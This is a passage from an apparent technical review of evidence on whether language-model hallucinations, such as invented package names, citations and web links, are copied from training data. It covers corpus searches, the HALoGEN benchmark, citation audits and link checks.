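Even after thorough removal of the relevant training text, a retrained model can often still produce the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia that learned about 660 of the facts in their test. They then deleted the sentences supporting those facts and trained a new model, which still got about 400 of them right. A model can sometimes guess an answer because it is common, or infer it from related facts. Deletion even corrected some errors. The original model failed a multiple-choice test on the Czech capital, but the model trained without the sentences about Warsaw chose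 Prague, because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer. If an output disappears in several retrained models, that is strong evidence that it depended on the deleted text, but the text may have contributed to the original model's output even if retrained models still produce it.

### Chance matches and baselines

Retraining is rarely practical, so most claims about copying rest on matches, and short matches are common. Barmina and colleagues collected sentences that did not occur whole in the corpora they searched, but parts of these sentences still matched, in runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average and 49 at most. Liu and colleagues found a similar result for ordinary human writing in their *Infini-gram* study. In documents they had kept separate from the corpus, the six tokens before a typical point in the text already occurred together somewhere in the corpus.

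A match between an output and training text needs a baseline, because a model can sometimes predict text it wasn't trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training corpus and of comparable passages that weren't in it. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the others, so about 24 percent of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.02 percent, so long matches are much stronger evidence of memorization.

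They also turned the comparison into a formal test. It scores the suspect text and N control texts, usually by the probability that the model assigns to them, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls equal or beat the suspect text, p is 5/1000, or 0.5 percent. This result is reliable only if the controls resemble the suspect text in source, format and length. The p-value also applies to one text at a time, so someone who tests 1,000 unseen texts at a 1 percent threshold should expect about ten false positives.

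References especially need such controls because they contain many stock parts, such as journal names, common surnames and phrases like "a systematic review". For the owl reference, reasonable controls would be references to real bird articles published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If these match the corpus in equally long runs, the owl reference's match is little evidence of memorization.

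It also matters which words match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgments by OLMo-2. The matches were mostly in the reasoning around a judgment, with few in the judgment itself. Similarly, a false reference may match the corpus only in the journal's name.

### Sources that a search misses

Exact search fails if the model has reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short pieces that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a standard ranking measure.

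Sometimes no single document contains the wording. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model assembles a memorized passage from several similar but not identical texts.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) partly solves the problem with a search that allows for substituted, added or missing words. It compares words by their vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. The software builds variants of the query one word at a time and discards any that do not occur in the corpus, which keeps their number manageable. A search of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 0.3 seconds. The software found test questions in training corpora that exact search had missed. But it still follows the word order of the query, so it would probably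 miss a free paraphrase or a translation. HALoGEN's Type C label (no source in the corpus) can therefore be wrong if the search misses a source.

A matching web page that first appeared after the training cutoff can't be the source, and its author may have copied the error from a chatbot. When the training corpus is secret, some researchers search a public collection of web pages instead. A match there shows that the text was available, but the developer may have filtered it out before training.

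Repetition is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems. A model that gives the same false reference in nine runs out of ten assigns it a high probability, but that probability need not come from a training text containing the reference. The miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" and the confident errors that Guo and Li's theorem predicts both arise without a source text. If decoding always picks the most probable token, the output will be the same every time, whether or not the model memorized it.

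### When the corpus is secret

Without access to the corpus, every method is weaker. The simplest is a web search for the suspicious wording. If a page with that wording existed before the training cutoff, copying is possible. Failing to find one proves little, because pages disappear and search engines leave some out. Liu and colleagues, the developers of OLMoTrace, note a similar limitation in a Google feature that compares the Gemini chatbot's answers with live search results, which are not the same as Gemini's training data.

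A completion probe gives the model the opening of a suspected source and checks whether it continues with the same words. A match is evidence of memorization only if the prompt itself didn't force the output. Cooper and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a published method that tries many artificial prompts until one produces the target text. The method made Llama 2 13B output a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. A failure to match is also hard to interpret, since a model may have trained on a text and still not reproduce it.

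Comparing successive models can narrow down when an error entered the training data, as a comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 did for "vegetative electron microscopy". If an older model never produces a phrase and a newer one does so reliably, the phrase may have come from data that only the newer model was trained on. But newer models are usually also larger, so the newer one might have memorized text that the older one was trained on but did not memorize.

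Membership tests are meant to determine whether a text was in the training data, typically from how low the model's loss on it is. Barmina and colleagues note that the reliability of these tests for large language models is disputed. Predictable text has a low loss even if it wasn't in the training data. Text from after the training cutoff can serve as a control, but it may also cover different subjects, and the test may then detect the change of subject rather than membership. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) found the clearest separation between training and unseen text in English and the greatest overlap in French, so a threshold chosen for one language may not suit another.

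A model that has just produced a reference probably assigns it a fairly high probability, whether it copied the reference or made it up, so a low loss on the reference is not evidence of copying. A better approach is to find a web page that contains the reference and run these tests on the surrounding sentences, which the model did not output. If those sentences score well above sentences from similar pages published after the training cutoff, the page was probably in the corpus, although the model could still have learned the reference from another copy.

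## Corpus searches: how often the invented item was in the data

HALoGEN gives the most direct estimate of how often a hallucinated item was already in the training text. Ravichander and colleagues ran its prompts on 14 models and collected about 150,000 responses. They then searched large text collections for the names of software packages that eight of the models had apparently invented, and found 48 percent of them. That figure probably overstates copying, because some names would match by chance and others belong to real software.

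### How the study counted errors

The nine tasks range from summarizing a news story to describing a meeting between two people whose lives did not overlap. Software split each response into checkable units, such as one imported package or one statement in a summary, and compared each unit with a single reference source. A language model made the comparisons for summaries, simplified texts and historical meetings. On samples of 100 units per task, it agreed with human annotators 91, 92 and 83 percent of the time, respectively, so the error counts for these tasks are somewhat unreliable.

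Hallucination rates depended heavily on the task. GPT-4's rate was about 4 percent for package names, 13 percent for facts in biographies and 86 percent for a set of difficult yes-or-no questions.

The package task used 1,085 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The software extracted every package that a model's Python code imported and looked it up in PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. If PyPI had no such name, the software checked the list of modules that come with Python itself. A name missing from both counted as hallucinated. Ravichander and colleagues then searched for these names in Dolma, the corpus of the OLMo model, and in two public collections of web text, C4 and OpenWebText:

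| Model | Text searched | Names found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 | 38% | 28–50% |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 | 43% | 31–57% |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 | 45% | 33–58% |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 | 51% | 39–63% |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42–75% |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 | 72% | 54–85% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 | 42% | 28–58% |
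| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 | 52% | 33–70% |
| All eight | | 176 of 367 | 48% | |

HALoGEN reports the counts and shares. The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty of a percentage from a small sample. They are wide, and most overlap. The total has no interval because several models produced the same names, so the 367 are not independent.

Each name counts once per model, however often the model used it. OLMo's code contained 149 imports that failed the check but only 73 different names. If the names OLMo repeated most were also the ones in the corpus, more than 38 percent of its hallucinated imports would have a match, but the table doesn't show whether they were.

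### Most of the matches were not mistakes in the corpus

Ravichander and colleagues read matching documents for five names from each model and found several explanations. Some names were local modules, which are files inside a programmer's own project. Others were classes or functions inside another package, or came from programs in other languages. Some packages were deprecated, meaning their maintainers no longer recommend them, and some had a different name in the index.

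None of these explanations involves a web page that recommends a nonexistent package. Local modules, functions and names from other languages are misplaced text, because they made sense in the original code. A real package that the index lists under a different name is a false alarm. In this task, a Type B label seldom seems to mean that the corpus contained an error, although this rests on a reading of only about 40 names.

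### Correct imports that failed the check

A Python package can have one name for installing it from the package index and another for importing it in code. For example, programmers install Django REST framework, a toolkit for building web services, as `djangorestframework` but import it as `rest_framework`. The import names `win32com` and `pythoncom` both come with `pywin32`, which lets Python programs control Windows software. HALoGEN's published table includes all three import names among its examples of hallucinated packages, but they are valid.

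The table lists 38 examples across the eight models, counting repeats, and at least 12 of them are real modules. Six of those 12 are the three names above. Another is `pybullet_data`, which comes with a physics simulator. The other five are robotics modules, such as `geometry_msgs` and `moveit_commander`, which programmers normally install with the Robot Operating System instead of from PyPI. Another eight of the 38 are placeholders like `my_class` and `your_module`, which the user is supposed to replace.

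These examples are not a random sample, so the same proportions may not hold for all 367 names. But they suggest one reason Llama-3-70B had the highest share of matches. Of its five examples, one is a placeholder and at least three are real modules. A better model may make fewer genuine errors, so false alarms make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

A larger study, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), allows a rough estimate of how much import names matter. It tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 200,000 programming requests. Earlier versions of the study had counted the import names of real packages as hallucinations. Correcting this cut the number of hallucinated mentions by 10 to 14 percent, depending on the model. Together with other corrections, such as for packages missing from an outdated list, it lowered each model's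 hallucination rate by about a fifth, to between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of all package mentions. The effect on HALoGEN could be larger, because HALoGEN took all its names from import statements, while Churilov also collected names from installation commands.

Correct import names were especially common among the names that several models shared. They made up 2 percent (54 of 2,299) of the Python names that the earlier versions had flagged, but 21 percent (26 of 121) of those that all five models had produced. A name that unrelated models "invent" may therefore be real and is worth checking.

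These rates are sensitive to the checking procedure. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average measured rate rose from 24.7 to 32.3 percent when the check did not allow for modules built into the programming language. HALoGEN avoided that mistake by using Python's own list of built-in modules.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a classifier that also flagged existing packages if their index entries looked suspicious. Of 179 names it flagged as hallucinated, about half were on PyPI. One was `skimage`, the correct import name for the image-processing package scikit-image. Code that imports `skimage` works if scikit-image is installed, but a command to install `skimage` requests a different package.

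The check also misses an invented name if somebody has registered a package under it. Attackers have a reason to register such names, since a user who follows the model's advice would install their code. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 hallucinated names had entered the indexes within about six months, at least one of them with malware. So far, this distorts the statistics much less than import names do.

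### Chance matches and stand-in corpora

HALoGEN does not estimate how many of its package matches would occur by chance, although short strings often match by accident. A name like `my_class` appears in many programs, so finding it in a corpus is very weak evidence of why a model produced it. A match for `ibm_power_ibmi_v1`, another of its examples, would be much stronger evidence.

Short matches are common in a large corpus. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, for every run of up to five tokens in three sets of ordinary questions. Almost every two-token run appeared in the corpus. Depending on the question set, 2 to 5 percent of three-token runs were missing, as were 9 to 21 percent of four-token runs and 25 to 44 percent of five-token runs.

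Many package names are only a few tokens long, so by this standard a match rate of 48 percent is not high. The comparison is imperfect, because names joined by underscores are rarer than ordinary phrases. A better control would recombine the parts of the invented names, so that `linked_brushes` and `clickhouse_client` would give `linked_client` and `clickhouse_brushes`. Chance could account for most of the 48 percent if 40 percent of the recombined names occurred in the corpus, but not if only 10 percent did.

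Only OLMo's row in the table uses the model's own training corpus. C4 stood in for the training data of the Llama models, and OpenWebText for that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These substitutes could bias the results in either direction. Neither is a collection of program code, so both could lack names that the real training data contained, but they could also include pages that the developers left out. OLMo's 38 percent is therefore the most reliable figure, and it is the lowest of the eight. It includes placeholders and possibly some valid imports, so the share of OLMo's truly invented names with a meaningful source is probably lower.

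### Deleted packages and names from other languages

A model might also reproduce the name of a package that existed when developers collected the training data but has since disappeared. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models and collecting 2.23 million package names, 19.7 percent of which were not in the relevant index. To avoid the problem with import names, they took names from installation commands and asked each model which packages its code needed.

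Spracklen and colleagues used old download records to identify 12,871 packages that had been available between 2020 and 2022 but were no longer on PyPI. Of the 76,489 different Python names the models had invented, only 133 (0.17 percent) matched one of these packages. The researchers had expected many more. The list would not include packages deleted before 2020, but those probably would not change the result much. Ravichander and colleagues found deprecated packages among the matches they read, but they did not report how many, so the two results need not conflict.

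Churilov identified at least 23 package names that models suggested after the indexes had removed malware published under them. A model could have learned such a name from text about the package, or the attacker and the model may have independently arrived at the same plausible name.

Names from other programming languages were more common. Of the invented Python names, 6,705, or 8.7 percent, belonged to real JavaScript packages. Spracklen and colleagues interpret this as models confusing the two languages. But the JavaScript index, npm, is far larger than Python's, and many plausible names are already taken there. Some matches may therefore be coincidental, so the 8.7 percent is better treated as an upper limit on this confusion. Churilov ran into a similar difficulty when measuring how close invented names were to real ones. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 81 were within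 two single-character changes of a real package, but with millions of names registered, that closeness is weak evidence of where they came from.

Two other findings from Spracklen and colleagues weigh against widespread copying. Most of the invented names were not slight misspellings, and 48.6 percent were at least six single-character changes away from any real package. The models also mostly invented different names, with 81 percent of names appearing in only one model's output. If the names came mainly from popular web pages, models trained on similar web data should share more of them. This evidence is indirect because models can memorize different parts of the same corpus. Neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Churilov searched a training corpus.

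### Meetings, senators and added details

The results for HALoGEN's other tasks were quite different. One task asks about a famous meeting between two people who could not have met. Falcon 40B, for instance, said that the comedian Joan Rivers wrote a play in 1965 with Irene Stefani, a missionary who died before Rivers was born. In 1,256 of 1,500 cases, OLMo answered as if the meeting had happened, while GPT-4 did so in only three.

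Ravichander and colleagues took 100 of these stories from each of three models, OLMo, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, and checked whether the two people's names ever occurred in the same document. They rarely did. Even a long list of famous people that included both names would have counted as a match, so finding so few matches is strong evidence that the stories had no source. The evidence is strongest for OLMo, because its actual training corpus was available.

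In the senator task, a model must say whether a US senator ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the correct answer is always no. Mixtral wrongly answered yes for Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania, naming John Breckinridge. For errors like this, the corpus searched for the Llama models commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the senator's correct college, which makes those errors Type A.

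Missing information therefore doesn't explain most of these errors. Models may be failing to recall facts they have seen, but the question format could also explain the errors. The model has to answer yes or no before it names anyone. Once it has said yes, any senator it names will be wrong, even if it could have correctly given that senator's college if asked directly.

For text simplification, Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements. About half added new information and about half replaced something in the original. In 32 of the 49 cases with a term they could check, the term appeared somewhere in the training data (65.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 51 to 77 percent). The share looks similar to the package results but is even harder to interpret, because a model that adds the wrong city to a text about a painter will usually choose a real city, whose name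 will be in any large corpus whether or not a document connects it with the painter.

There was less evidence of copying in summaries. Among the better models, 83 percent of the errors came from misreading the supplied article, for example by attaching an action to the wrong person. The other 17 percent introduced a fact from outside the article. OLMo introduced outside facts more often, in 46 percent of a further sample of 50 errors. Ravichander and colleagues sampled ten relevant training documents for each of these facts that was specific enough to trace, and found no support. They may have missed a source, because ten documents is a small sample from a corpus of this size.

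They did not trace invented scientific references in the same way, although those are the errors for which copying would be easiest to recognize.

### Whether coverage predicts errors

If missing training text caused most hallucinations, how often the words of a question or answer occur in the corpus should predict errors. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested this with two RedPajama models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose training corpus they could search. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the model answers from memory, and CoQA, where the answer is usually a short phrase in a supplied passage.

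They measured prediction with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the frequency of the question's wording in the corpus reached only about 0.6. For CoQA it had no measurable predictive value, which makes sense because the passage supplies the information. The average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer was a better predictor on all three datasets.

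Up to a point, answers that were more common in the corpus were more likely to be right. Extremely common strings were often wrong because they tended to be stock phrases or fragments rather than real answers. In CoQA, an answer's frequency was a fairly strong sign of correctness when the test required an exact match with the reference answer, but a noticeably weaker one under a more lenient test.

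Zhang, Gotti and colleagues then trained small decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements, to separate right from wrong answers, using equal numbers of each. Adding corpus frequencies to the model's own probabilities raised accuracy from 58.8 to 72.7 percent on NQ-Open. Accuracy rose from 77.3 to 78.1 percent on TriviaQA, less than the variation between runs, and from 71.2 to 72.8 percent on CoQA, only slightly more than that variation.

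The NQ-Open gain is less impressive than it looks. A single cut-off on the model's probability, without a tree, reached 64.2 percent, and results on this set varied widely between runs. A second way of scoring frequency gave only 55.2 percent with the same kind of tree. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues also found that corpus frequencies helped catch a formatting failure, in which the model repeated the marker that introduces a question instead of answering it. This helps detect errors but has little to do with missing knowledge.

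Frequency was an even poorer guide in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), which asked models for codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives every medical concept a number. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often models hallucinated its code was −0.04, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. However, the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a disease that doctors mention often may still have a code that rarely appears on the web.

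Combinations of names are more informative than the frequency of single words. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks sentences written by OLMo-2 models against the models' 4-trillion-token corpus. The system looks up the people, places and works in each sentence. If a sentence connects two names that never occur within the same 1,000 tokens of the corpus, the system searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one case, a model confidently named Mario Camerini as a film's director, and the system caught the error because his name and the film's title never appeared together in the corpus.

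If the names in the question are rare, the system also searches before the model starts to answer. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, its accuracy was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Part of this gain comes from the Wikipedia text, so it does not measure how many errors lacked a source. It does suggest that a claim is suspect if its parts never appear together in the corpus, even when each part is common. Many recombinations would fit this description. But finding the parts together does not confirm the claim, as Min and colleagues point out, because a document can mention two names and say something else about them.

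They also used the OLMo-2 corpus as a stand-in for the secret training data of other models. Accuracy on one question set was 14.1 points higher than with the best alternative for Qwen2.5-32B, and 8.7 points higher for GPT-5-chat. Large web corpora apparently overlap enough that one can show roughly what is in another model's training data. This makes HALoGEN's use of C4 and OpenWebText more reasonable for estimating overall rates, but searching those corpora cannot establish that Llama or GPT-4 learned a particular package name from a particular page.

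## Checking citations and links against public records

Anyone can check whether a paper or web page exists without seeing a model's training corpus, because many library catalogues, citation databases and web archives are public. These records are good evidence of whether a reference is real, but much weaker evidence of where a false one came from. Still, a false reference sometimes contains enough real details to identify the papers they came from.

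### Famous papers and obscure ones

Few papers are likely to be singleton facts, so statistical theory suggests that most errors in models' references are failures of recall. If so, errors should become rarer as a paper becomes better known. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, tested this by asking GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Niimi looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. In an extended analysis of the same records, Niimi classed 15 as completely correct and 68 as real papers with some details wrong. The other 17 matched no known paper.

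For 81 of the references to real papers, Niimi measured how closely the model's version resembled the true one. Software compared the two versions by meaning, and identical references scored 1. The score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, and rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations.

Niimi concluded that GPT-4.1 recalls references almost word for word once a paper has more than about 1,000 citations. The extended analysis puts this threshold at 1,248, the lowest citation count among the near-perfect references, and a fitted curve puts the midpoint of the transition at about 90. Even above 1,248 citations, GPT-4.1 made errors. It gave the wrong year, journal and page numbers for a paper with 12,218 citations, and the wrong first author for one with 3,143.

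Among the 68 partly wrong references, the accuracy of titles and first authors rose steadily with citation count. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers improved only slightly with citation count, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to it (a correlation of 0.04). Niimi attributes these differences to people mentioning titles and first authors wherever they discuss a paper, while page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. Niimi suggests that the model gives a year typical of the topic.

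A simpler possible explanation for the years is that the model copied 2023 from Niimi's prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample entry with that year. All four representative errors printed in the extended paper have the year 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The comparison also leaves out the 15 completely correct references, in which the year was right.

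Citation count is a proxy for how often a reference appears in the training corpus, which OpenAI has not published. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so they include citations too recent to be in that data. Many citing papers may also be missing from the corpus, while blogs and course pages that mention a paper may be in it. A more direct test would use a model whose training corpus is public, such as OLMo, and count how often each title, author list and page range occurs in that corpus.

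The results fit a model failing to recall information better than they fit the information being missing from its training data. About half of the 100 references had at least 818 citations, yet only 15 were completely correct. The titles of papers cited that often had almost certainly appeared in the training data many times.

### Real papers counted as invented

Checking 100 references by hand is feasible, but larger audits rely on software, which can mistake a real paper for an invented one. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten small and mid-sized models that could not search the web. The citations covered structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software looked up each citation in three databases and scored the closest match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year.

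In the main results, Naser counts every citation that scores below 80 points as hallucinated. By that standard, error rates ranged from 11.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard is strict enough that a citation with the right title, half the right authors and the wrong year would get about 70 points and count as hallucinated, even though the paper exists.

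To test the software, Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 75 citations from each of three groups:

| Points | Citations checked | Found to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 75 | 75 |
| 65 to 79 | 75 | 71 |
| Below 65 | 75 | 8 |

Eight papers in the lowest group were real, so even a citation with a poor match can be genuine. The middle group matters more because it made up 58 percent of the citations counted as hallucinated in the main results, and nearly all the citations sampled from it were real. Lowering the cut-off to 65 points reduces Haiku 4.5's error rate from 56.8 to 22.8 percent, and that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 33.5 to 11.8 percent.

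Applying the proportions in the table to all 69,557 citations suggests that about 17 percent were to papers that don't exist, compared with 42 percent by the stricter count. This estimate is rough because the samples were small and GPT-4.1-mini may have accepted some citations that attached the wrong authors to a real title.

Citations also failed the strict test more often when Naser asked for recent papers (74 percent) than for the most important papers on a topic (55 percent). The overall failure rate was lower, at 42 percent, probably because the full set also includes prompts in which the models chose papers from a supplied list.

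Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and found that between 14 and 95 percent of their citations were invalid. Two of the models had different error rates in Naser's audit: DeepSeek-V3.1 had 14 percent in *GHOSTCITE* and 29 percent in Naser's, while Llama 4 Maverick had 46 percent in *GHOSTCITE* and 34 percent in Naser's. Citation error rates therefore depend heavily on the topics, the prompt and the method of checking.

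Xu and colleagues compared only titles, and their software searched the web if the scholarly databases had no match. When they hand-checked 400 of the citations the software had marked invalid, 392 were invalid. But like HALoGEN's title check, this method accepts a real title with invented authors.

### A phantom rate that fell from 17 percent to 0.14 percent

Auditing the reference lists of finished papers is harder, because most of those references are real. Suppose one reference in 1,000 is fabricated and the software wrongly flags one real reference in 100. Even if it catches every fabrication, it will flag about ten real references for each fabricated one.

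Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 conference papers. Their software flagged 2,530, and 16 research assistants spent about a month reviewing them. Just over half (1,301) were valid, and another 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources. The other 739 were invalid, including 136 that pointed to a real paper but had serious errors, such as a wrong title.

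In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to nothing that existed. İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after a reader's question prompted a second look. The original software had read the references from PDF files, where the spaces between words often disappear. When a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, ran into the web address printed after it, the software looked up the whole string, found nothing and labelled the identifier as hallucinated. It also treated pieces of tables and captions as references and extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

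For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and searched for them in four public databases. Software confirmed most of them, and İlter reviewed 326 doubtful cases with help from Claude. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated, or 0.14 percent (95 percent interval, 0.08 to 0.25 percent).

İlter also traced the 939 citations behind the original 17 percent. Of these, 731 matched an entry in the source files, and none of those was fabricated. The remaining 208 were probably fragments of other text. The first audit had also missed all 13 real fabrications, nine of them in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

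The new figure has its own weaknesses. Nobody else checked İlter's verdicts, and 280 of the 326 doubtful cases did not get an individual search. İlter could not resolve four references, but even if all four were fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19 percent.

This rate is compatible with the much higher ones that Naser and Xu and colleagues found for models, because İlter audited papers that people had prepared and posted online. Many of the references probably never came from a chatbot, and authors may have removed some false ones before posting. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. The audit shows how badly a faulty check can exaggerate fabrication, but it can't measure how often a model's raw output is false.

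### References assembled from real papers

İlter calls nine of the 13 fabrications "chimeric references". These are recombinations, though most also contain some invented details. One of them concerns REPE, a real method for interpreting spoken requests in several languages:

| Part | Reference in the survey paper | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", with a subtitle that mentions both levels of alignment |
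| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Published in | Main proceedings of the EMNLP conference, 2024 | Short papers of the ACL conference, 2024 |
| DOI | Correct form for that conference | A different DOI |

The method's name, the year and some of the technical vocabulary are right. The surname Chen is in both author lists, but it is so common that this could be a coincidence. The rest of the reference is plausible for the subject but does not match the real paper.

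Such references can pass simple checks. A title search may lead to the real paper, and the false title then looks like a careless version of the true one. İlter's software classed eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches for this reason. Looking up an identifier can be even more misleading. One survey cited the real paper on Self-Refine, a method by which models revise their own answers, with the correct preprint number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Comparing author names exposed only two of the nine chimeric references, because some of the false titles no longer led to the real paper.

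Public records cannot show whether a model or a person produced these entries. In one survey, the same two invented co-authors appear on different references. In another, real systems are credited to generic pairs of names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". İlter thinks independent human slips are a less plausible explanation for these clusters but does not claim to have proved that a model was responsible.

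Another entry names "Jo, A." as the author of a real *Nature* article by two other people. The article's illustrator was Pawel Jońca, so the apparently invented name probably came from software that misread the credits. İlter did not count the entry as a fabrication.

Niimi's records contain a similar mixture that certainly came from a model. GPT-4.1 listed a 2023 article by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in *Communications of the ACM*. Goodfellow's group published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. The false reference combines the title of the first with the journal of the second.

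Niimi notes that the words "A Review and New Perspectives" belong to neither paper and compares them to the wording of survey articles. They are the exact subtitle of a well-known 2013 article on representation learning by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. Bengio and Courville also co-wrote both Goodfellow papers. The phrase therefore seems more likely to come from a third real source than to be invented, although only the training corpus could show whether the model took it from there. The reference still scored 0.914 for similarity to the 2020 paper, so a reference can score highly despite a false title, year and page range.

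### Dead links and links that never worked

Links allow a further check, because web archives keep copies of pages that have since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used these copies to separate links that once worked from links that probably never did. Their software requests each page and, if the request fails, looks for a copy from any date in the Wayback Machine, a large public web archive. They call a failed link stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't. They do not count pages that refuse access as failures, because many publishers' sites block automated visitors.

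They applied the test to ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that had answered research questions using web search. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the links failed, and 3 to 13 percent of all links had no archive record. The "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rates.

A missing archive record does not prove that a model invented the link, since the Wayback Machine has missed many real pages. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that refused access. But real pages missing from the archive inflate the measured hallucination rate, so the true rate could be above or below their estimate.

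About two-thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research system were stale, meaning that the page had once existed but was gone. These systems were searching the web, and a search index can keep listing a page after it has gone. Rao and colleagues interpret stale links as a sign that the system did search, using an index that was partly out of date. Memorization would be a good explanation if the model had no web access, because it could have learned the address from training data collected while the page existed.

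The second part of Rao and colleagues' study supports this interpretation. They collected 168,021 links for three other models from the records of the search tools, not from the text of the answers. Between 4.2 and 9.4 percent still failed. Memorization can't explain those failures, because the search tools supplied the links.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that chatbots also rely mainly on search results in everyday use. On each platform, about 5 percent or fewer of the cited links came from outside the search results. By the same archive test, 1 to 2 percent of cited links counted as hallucinated, but the search engine had returned some of these. Those are probably false alarms, since a search engine would rarely list a page that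 had never existed.

In the study by Rao and colleagues, by contrast, none of the roughly 110 failed links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archive record. If the models had been recalling real addresses from training, some of those pages should have been in the archive, so it is more likely that the models made the addresses up. Plausible addresses are easy to make up because many consist of a site's name, a date and a few words from a title. Rao and colleagues suggest that deep research systems may produce false links in a similar way, by blending the patterns of pages they have retrieved.

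Rao and colleagues also turned the test into a free tool called urlhealth and let three models use it to check and replace their own links. On 435 questions, the share of failed links fell as follows:

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement depended on how well the model used the tool. In an earlier trial with the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5 percent of the final links still didn't work. The model ran the check but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds of correction.

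The tool also could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links in a full browser and found that 11 percent were dead. At that rate, the unclassified links would add one or two percentage points to the failure rate in the final answers. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

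### What agreement between models shows

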